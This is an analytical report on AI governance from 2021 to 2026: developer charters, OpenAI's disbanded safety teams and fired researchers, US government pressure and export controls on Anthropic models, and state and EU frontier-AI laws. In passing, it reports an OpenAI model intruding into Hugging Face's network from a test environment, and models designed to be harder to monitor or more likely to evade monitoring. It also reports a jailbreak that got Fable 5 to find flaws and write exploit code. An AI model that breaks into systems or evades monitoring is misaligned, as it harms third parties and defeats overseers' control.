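Changing a company's stated purpose usually requires more people's consent than changing its safety framework. Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions, up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. The board and a majority of the voting shares would normally have had to approve this amendment, but neither had to warn the public. Anthropic does not have to file its mission with the tax authorities every year, and the old wording became easy to find only after Stein-Perlman obtained the documents from Delaware.

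The new purpose matches the name of Anthropic's trust, which may be why the company adopted it. The change doesn't look like a retreat from safety. Directors could use the old or the new wording to defend withholding or releasing a model, so the amendment probably mattered much less than the loss of the pause commitment.

OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission in its annual tax filings, so outsiders can trace changes to it. Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation must also approve any change to the mission in the company's corporate charter and give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. Neither procedure covered the promise to help a safer rival, which appeared only in the OpenAI Charter, so Altman could leave it out of his April 2026 principles.

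### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Safety staff may notice a danger or a weakened promise before the directors do, but they rarely have the power to stop a release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, who cited The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, the employees raised the problem but could not make anyone act on it.

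OpenAI has repeatedly broken up the teams that might raise such warnings. The Next Web traces the pattern to May 2024, when the company dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team that October, after the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months.

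In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. The team reportedly closed at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

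OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, separate senior staff now handled separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether these people still made up a team.

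OpenAI has been moving safety work closer to the researchers and engineers who build its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Safety staff who work beside them can catch problems early, while a separate team might not see a model until its launch date is set. But some dangers span several subjects. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to obtain more computing power and then improve itself. If one group assessed hacking and another assessed self-improvement, each might find its own part of the risk tolerable, so Jain and the Safety Advisory Group would have to consider their findings together.

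### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the intrusion independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

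OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It also insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

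The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had fired them. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, although he said "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

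On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In it, they deny leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had worked on industry-wide limits on such designs, and they say the leak undermined that work. Balesni had discussed his part of the work with board members and senior executives and believed they supported it. The researchers had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised this with them.

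They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, not to make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already asked OpenAI why it had released Astra when it knew the model was harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

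According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

An AI developer has good reasons to punish leaks, because a competitor or a foreign government could use details of its models. Disappearing messages make it harder to establish what someone shared, but they are common among people who care about privacy and are not evidence of a leak by themselves. Without the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or used it to remove inconvenient employees. The Wall Street Journal had reported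 a similar dispute in February, after OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

The October dismissals could weaken the staff's role as a check even if OpenAI was right about all three people. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed may avoid them, and the directors would then learn less. Clear written rules would reduce this effect without requiring OpenAI to tolerate leaks. The members of Congress went further and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

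Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a possible breach anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and at least one director must receive any report about the safety officer. The board can change these rules in the same way as the promise to pause, so employees also need legal protection.

### A petition that the employers supported

Employees of competing AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, it had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026 and 1,171 by the next day. Korbak and his co-authors count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

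The petition's signatories wanted only the option to slow down later, and did not ask any company to stop. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), slightly overstates their request. They argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Many of the signatories were managers, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition from their official accounts. Meta's chief scientist signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that centralised regulation and predictions of doom were more dangerous, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Other critics suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they feared being overtaken.

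The petition put pressure on the government but very little on the employers. OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave in November 2023 unless the board gave in, but the signatories of 2026 made no threat and asked for something their own chief executives wanted. The petition is more useful as evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Employees of several competitors agreed that no company could safely rely on the others to slow down, the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause.

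### Learning or erosion

Anthropic's explanation for revising its policy is partly that it learned the old one did not work, and partly that the old one was becoming too burdensome to keep. The ambiguous test results are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they do little to justify dropping the pause. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards, and it could have kept doing so. Its better argument is that a pause by one company might leave the world no safer. This may well be true, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its competitors would make the same argument.

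The timing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, which is the right time to fix a bad rule but also a company's last chance to drop a promise without openly breaking it. Mythos Preview came out less than two months later, so management may already have had some idea of how capable its next models would be.

Anthropic's later behaviour would be better evidence. If it dropped its promise to pause because others would not join it, it should support a law that binds every developer and restore the promise once such a law exists. If it then finds a new reason not to pause, erosion of its commitment is the more likely explanation. Outsiders can run an earlier test by comparing each new set of Anthropic's public safety goals with the previous one, because the company has said it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to meet it.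 They can also check whether Anthropic changes course after an outside reviewer disagrees with a Risk Report.

OpenAI's pause in August and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that it was still willing to accept delays for safety. The dismissals and the loss of several safety teams suggest the opposite, but that evidence is less clear because OpenAI disputes the most damaging accounts. METR's access is easier to check. If OpenAI gives METR the employee-like access that Altman promised, and METR can publish findings that embarrass the company, it will be harder to argue that the October dismissals were meant to keep outsiders away.

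## The US government as customer, tester and gatekeeper, 2024 to 2026

METR could study the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI had asked it to. Similarly, in 2024 the US government's testers could see an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. By the summer of 2026, without any new law on releases, the government had made Anthropic withdraw its two best models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. It had also tried to make Anthropic accept military uses that the company had ruled out.

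### Testing by invitation

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release since 2024. Their agreements with the government give it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every leading developer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that many of the other leading developers later began sharing their models too.

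CAISI can't stop a release under these agreements. If it found that a new model could guide a novice through making a virus, it could warn the developer, but the developer could still release the model. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can stop sending models, and so can a new owner who finds the tests slow or embarrassing. A later administration could lose interest or close the centre.

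The tests are still useful, partly because directors depend on what management tells them. A director who doubts a staff report could ask to see CAISI's findings. A company that released a model after a written government warning would struggle to claim later that it had not known of the danger.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use AI more freely than Anthropic would allow. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept similar wording, according to Bot Mutiny's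 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

The two sets of terms lead to different results wherever the law is permissive. If the law lets an agency buy Americans' location records from data brokers, Hegseth's wording would let the agency use Claude to profile everyone in a city from those records. Anthropic's terms would forbid this, even if government lawyers had approved the project.

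Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. The formal determination followed on 3 March. No American company had received one before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

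A supply-chain risk designation keeps a product out of the Pentagon's systems but does not require the company to change the product or its terms. Hegseth's first announcement went much further. Had it taken effect as written, Pentagon contractors might have had to stop renting Anthropic the computers that run its models. The ban that remained after the first court rulings was narrower. MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that Anthropic could keep working with other agencies while the lawsuits continued.

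The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief.

| | Designation under a defence procurement law | Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
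| Later ruling | Ruled against the Pentagon again in August | Upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was likely to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The August court victory, reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), did not return Claude to the Pentagon, because the other designation was still in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

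In September, a D.C. Circuit majority held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. Anthropic replied that this reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticised the ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

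The full D.C. Circuit may well take Anthropic's case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force when he wrote on 20 November.

Hegseth has a serious argument, because the armed forces answer to elected officials and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier that decides which lawful operations its software will support. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by buying from someone else. The designation went further by keeping Claude out of contractors' military work and labelling Anthropic a security risk, and it followed an open refusal by Anthropic. Other suppliers probably noticed. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government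 moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

Anthropic's two prohibitions were only contract terms. Its management could have dropped them by signing Hegseth's version, without a charter amendment or a shareholder vote, and a new owner that needed the revenue could quickly do the same. The refusal is fairly good evidence of how Anthropic's current leaders behave under pressure, because Anthropic lost a customer and spent months in court as a result. Refusing may also have helped the company with employees and customers who dislike military AI.

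### A voluntary framework with a classified threshold

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over its limits, Mythos Preview's hacking ability led the White House to take an interest in releases. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to show their strongest models to the government early. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the process works like this:

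1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
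4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before even a restricted release. If the order had existed in April, Anthropic could have given officials a month with Mythos Preview before any of the organisations it selected received the model. But the threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

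Developers can ignore all of this without breaking any rule. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a national security law site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one, because the order does not rely on any statute that would allow it. A president can also withdraw an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

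The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary approach could miss dangers if major developers don't take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that government systems that hold sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, still listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could hurt safety, because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

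### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to compulsory powers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

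Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before giving Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might get the models, but did not explain what had made the restrictions necessary.

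The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. A developer that already checked passports could have kept selling to Americans, including criminals. Export controls worked as a recall in this case largely because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American.

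Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everybody would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. Its later tests supported its objection to the evidence. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

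A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in responding to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The official was criticizing how the company behaved once it knew of the jailbreak, while Anthropic's tests concern how dangerous the jailbreak was. Both sides could be partly right, and the government has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

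The government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says that it, American officials, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Either the testers missed something important, or the officials who ordered the withdrawal gave the tests little weight. The second seems more likely if Anthropic is right that CAISI's researchers later examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

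To get the models back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

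Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, provide technical staff and computing power for tests, and warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks. No law required these promises, and a different board could withdraw them, though it would know that Commerce could send another letter.

Unlike most outsiders, Lutnick could overrule a developer, and he stopped two models in one evening. But the public had already used Fable 5 for three days, and he could not have recalled it if Anthropic had published its weights.

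### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

OpenAI limited its next launch without receiving a letter. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had not planned this restriction and added it at the White House's request, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Altman called the change "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not think this kind of process should "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

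Conner argues that these events amount to a licensing system. It developed in several steps, and officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. A developer may legally refuse a request to wait. But by the time OpenAI received its request, Fable 5 had been off the market for two weeks, and few companies would risk the same treatment to launch a model slightly earlier.

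This argument is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI, but "licensing" suggests a more regular process than the one that took place. The developers had no known standard to meet, no deadline and nowhere to appeal, all of which a licence applicant normally has. At least on paper, they also did not need permission for every release. The public record shows that the government can intervene when it chooses, which may catch fewer dangerous models than real licensing would and leaves more room for favouritism.

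Conner worries most about favouritism. Under a secret framework, a president could give his own party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress.

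Anthropic wants something similar. On the night it shut down Fable 5, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators similarly argued that the government "cannot be passive" after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's network, but warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models with downloadable weights.

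The James Madison Institute opposes giving the government such a choke point because it expects any administration that inherits one to use it for political ends. It prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would voluntarily give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would give officials time to prepare, but Anthropic's work with the government before launching Fable 5 did not prevent the dispute.

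### Pressure in both directions

In March the Pentagon punished Anthropic for putting too many limits on Claude, and in June the Commerce Department punished it for having safeguards that were too weak. These positions are compatible, because a government may want a powerful model without restrictions for its own forces and with strong restrictions for everybody else. But then the officials who review a model's dangerous abilities may also want to use them.

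The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify, although the NSA itself breaks into foreign networks. Its experts are probably among the best judges of the danger, but they could also have the model for a month before the hospitals and banks that need to defend themselves. The order provides for limits on how officials use this access, but the details are in the unpublished framework. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

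In late June, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and also needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best models. There is no public evidence that officials linked the two disputes, but a company in that position has an obvious reason to settle. A process with published reasons and deadlines would make it easier to tell whether someone had used one dispute to win the other.

Officials can keep a dangerous ability from the public only by restraining every developer that has it, but they need just one willing supplier to get a model for a use that Anthropic forbids. Anthropic therefore protected its own rules by refusing, but it could not by itself prevent the military from doing the work with another company's model. A trust or safety committee can hold back a model that officials would have allowed, but it can't release one that Commerce has blocked.

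### Golden shares and state stakes

None of these powers lets the government approve a developer's new owner. It could gain that power by owning part of the company. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters, shifting jobs abroad and closing certain plants, but no claim on profits. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois plant after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto.

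In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive under government programmes. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the golden share is much more useful for controlling risky decisions.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a change of control, the publication of weights or the weakening of a safety framework. In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, a buyer of 51 could still replace the board, but the new directors would need the government's consent to repeal the release policy. If the charter protects the golden share as a separate class, the buyer can't remove the veto through an ordinary vote. However, the veto would not require anyone to test a model, and it would do little good if officials learned of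 a release on the day it happened.

The government also has no simple way to obtain such a share. It got one in US Steel because a foreign buyer needed approval on national security grounds. An American buyer of an American developer needs no such approval, so unless Congress required the share by law, officials would have to offer money, contracts or something else the company wants.

A large stake in ordinary shares would create a different problem. If the government owned 10% of a developer and delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by $20 billion, taxpayers would lose $2 billion on paper. A government should still accept that loss to avoid $50 billion in damage to the public. But the loss would be visible the same day, and the avoided damage would never appear in any budget. A golden share with no claim on profits avoids this conflict.

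Neither kind of share solves the problem the Pentagon dispute exposed, because an administration that can veto a developer's merger could make its approval conditional on the company accepting "any lawful use". A charter could reduce this risk by giving the veto to an independent agency, limiting the veto to a short list of decisions and requiring written reasons that a court can review.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Is it public? | Does it bind a new owner? | Has the government used it? |
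|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | A developer has a major new model | The agreements do not provide for public reporting of tests | Only while the new owner chooses to take part | Yes, since 2024 |
| Supply-chain risk designation | The Pentagon finds that a product endangers its systems | Yes, though some of the reasons emerged only in court | It follows the product, but the owner can keep its terms and lose the work | Yes, against Anthropic in 2026 |
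| Framework under the June 2026 order | The NSA's director rates a model as "covered" | The order is public, but the threshold and the framework are not | No, because it is voluntary | Unclear |
| Export-control letter | Commerce tells a company that it needs a licence | Not automatically; reporters obtained the letter to Anthropic | Yes if someone buys the company; a buyer of the model alone would probably need a new letter | Yes, from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
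| Golden share | The company plans a decision on the veto list | Usually, if the veto is in the charter | Yes | Reportedly as a threat, at US Steel in 2025 |
| Minority state stake | A shareholder vote | Usually, in a listed company | The state keeps its votes but can lose to a majority | The government took a stake in Intel in 2025 |

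## What the laws require of a developer and of its next owner, 2025 to 2026

Three US states and the European Union passed laws that bind the developers of the largest AI models, while the US federal government relied on letters, contracts and voluntary tests. All four laws require developers to manage severe risks and report serious incidents, but none lets an official decide who may own a developer or sit on its board.

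The three state laws share much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. The EU AI Act is broader, and many developers follow its rules for large models through a voluntary code of practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (large models) |
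|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | From August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Must the developer name its owners? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must it do after rewriting its safety framework? | Publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The same | The same | Under the code, send the new version to the European Commission within five business days |
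| How soon must it report a serious incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Must it pay for a yearly independent audit? | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Does the law protect whistleblowers? | Yes | Not in this act | Yes | Yes, through the EU's general whistleblower rules |
| What is the highest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

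### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10^25 operations, and it has no revenue test.

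A developer's affiliates include its parent company, so a sale can change which duties apply. If a developer with $200 million in revenue joins a group with $10 billion, it becomes a large developer. If the group later sells it to an investor with little other revenue, the developer could escape most of the state duties while running the same models.

### A sale followed by a rewrite

Suppose a buyer acquires all the shares of a developer covered by all four laws in March 2028. The developer's framework forbids the public release of any model with serious hacking ability, but in April the new board deletes that rule.

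A developer that is sold remains the same legal person, so it keeps all its duties. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require it to tell California about the new owner. If it rewrites its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could release a model capable of hacking during those 30 days, as long as it published a summary of its risk assessment by launch.

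California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so these documents now have more force than company policy alone. But in the example, the framework no longer forbids the release. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitors have no such rule" would probably be enough. A false justification could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which carries a fine of up to $1 million.

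In New York, the developer would have to do all this and also renew its disclosure statement, because its list of owners has changed. The law, in the version from the New York State Senate, forbids a large developer to operate a model in the state without a current statement. The state's AI office has no stated power to reject a statement because it distrusts the buyer. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 after a year.

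The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted documents. The auditor must check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for safety. This assessment is the closest the three state laws come to examining who can stop a release. If the buyer stripped the safety officer of real authority, the auditor could report it, and the company would have to publish the report with some redactions. But the auditor could not restore the deleted rule or treat its deletion as a violation.

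Of the four, only the EU could object to the substance of the rewrite. The AI Act itself requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the buyer can't remove that duty by editing a company document. The Commission could demand stronger safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, but only for the European market, and it would have no power over the sale.

The EU can also impose much larger fines than New York or Illinois. It could fine a developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue up to €600 million, while either state could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the final text.

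### When the buyer takes only the model

The state laws impose duties on whoever trained a model or began to train it. A company that bought finished weights from a bankrupt developer could therefore argue that it did not have to provide a framework, risk summary or incident reports for that model. If the company trained the model further, the original training would count towards the size threshold, but the laws do not make clear whether the company would then be the model's developer. The EU imposes duties on the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A buyer that relaunched the model under its own brand might therefore have to meet the EU duties.

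New York almost closed this gap. An earlier State Senate text treated anyone who received all the intellectual property rights in a model as its developer, provided the seller kept none. The clause was still in the 2025 bill that went to the governor, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, but the final law omits it. Even that clause would not have covered a licence-and-hire deal, because the seller in such a deal keeps the right to use its technology.

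New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement whenever the ownership of a model changes. But only a large frontier developer has to file one, so a buyer that has never trained a large model may be exempt. The penalty clauses refer to "any person" who operates such a model, so the states could argue that the buyer is not exempt.

### Owners on paper

New York and Illinois both require a privately held developer to name everyone who holds an interest of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. Federal securities rules partly cover the holders this leaves out, because investors must disclose holdings of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares.

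These lists might not show who controls a developer. OpenAI's would name both Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation but wouldn't show that only the Foundation appoints directors. Anthropic's might omit its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board through shares with no economic rights, because neither state defines "interest" clearly enough to settle whether such shares count. Officials would learn more if developers also had to report who can appoint directors and who can stop a release.

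### Incidents and whistleblowers

The definition of a reportable incident is a bigger weakness than the deadlines. Under all three state laws, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. If thieves stole the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, the developer might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or the damage passed $1 billion.

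California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The OpenAI model that entered Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 began in a test environment, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so the intrusion may not have met the definition.

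Large developers must separately send each state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a danger before any incident or release, though the states keep them confidential.

Staff may be a faster source of information. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger. The laws protect reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. They do not mention journalists or outside testers such as METR, so they would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak, who believes he lost his job at OpenAI because of his conversations with METR.

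Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it. OpenAI's old board relied heavily on what Altman and a few executives told it, and such a channel would have given it another source. A quarterly report could arrive after a model's release, since a company can release a model within weeks of the first warning, but the law allows the company to tell its directors sooner.

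### Consent before a change of control

Federal law restricts the sale of banks and nuclear power plants more than the sale of AI developers. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants to buy control of an American bank must normally give its regulator 60 days' notice. A quarter of the votes counts as control, and sometimes a tenth is enough. The regulator can refuse a buyer who lacks the money, competence or integrity to own a bank. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consent in writing before control of a nuclear power plant's licence passes to someone else, even indirectly through a sale of the parent company.

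If similar rules covered AI developers, the buyer of 51 shares in the opening example could not replace the board in a day. It would first have to explain its plans, and the regulator could make approval conditional on keeping the release policy for, say, three years. The main argument for such rules, as in banking and nuclear power, is that a bad owner could do great harm to outsiders. A review before the sale would also stop an unsuitable buyer before it could publish any weights.

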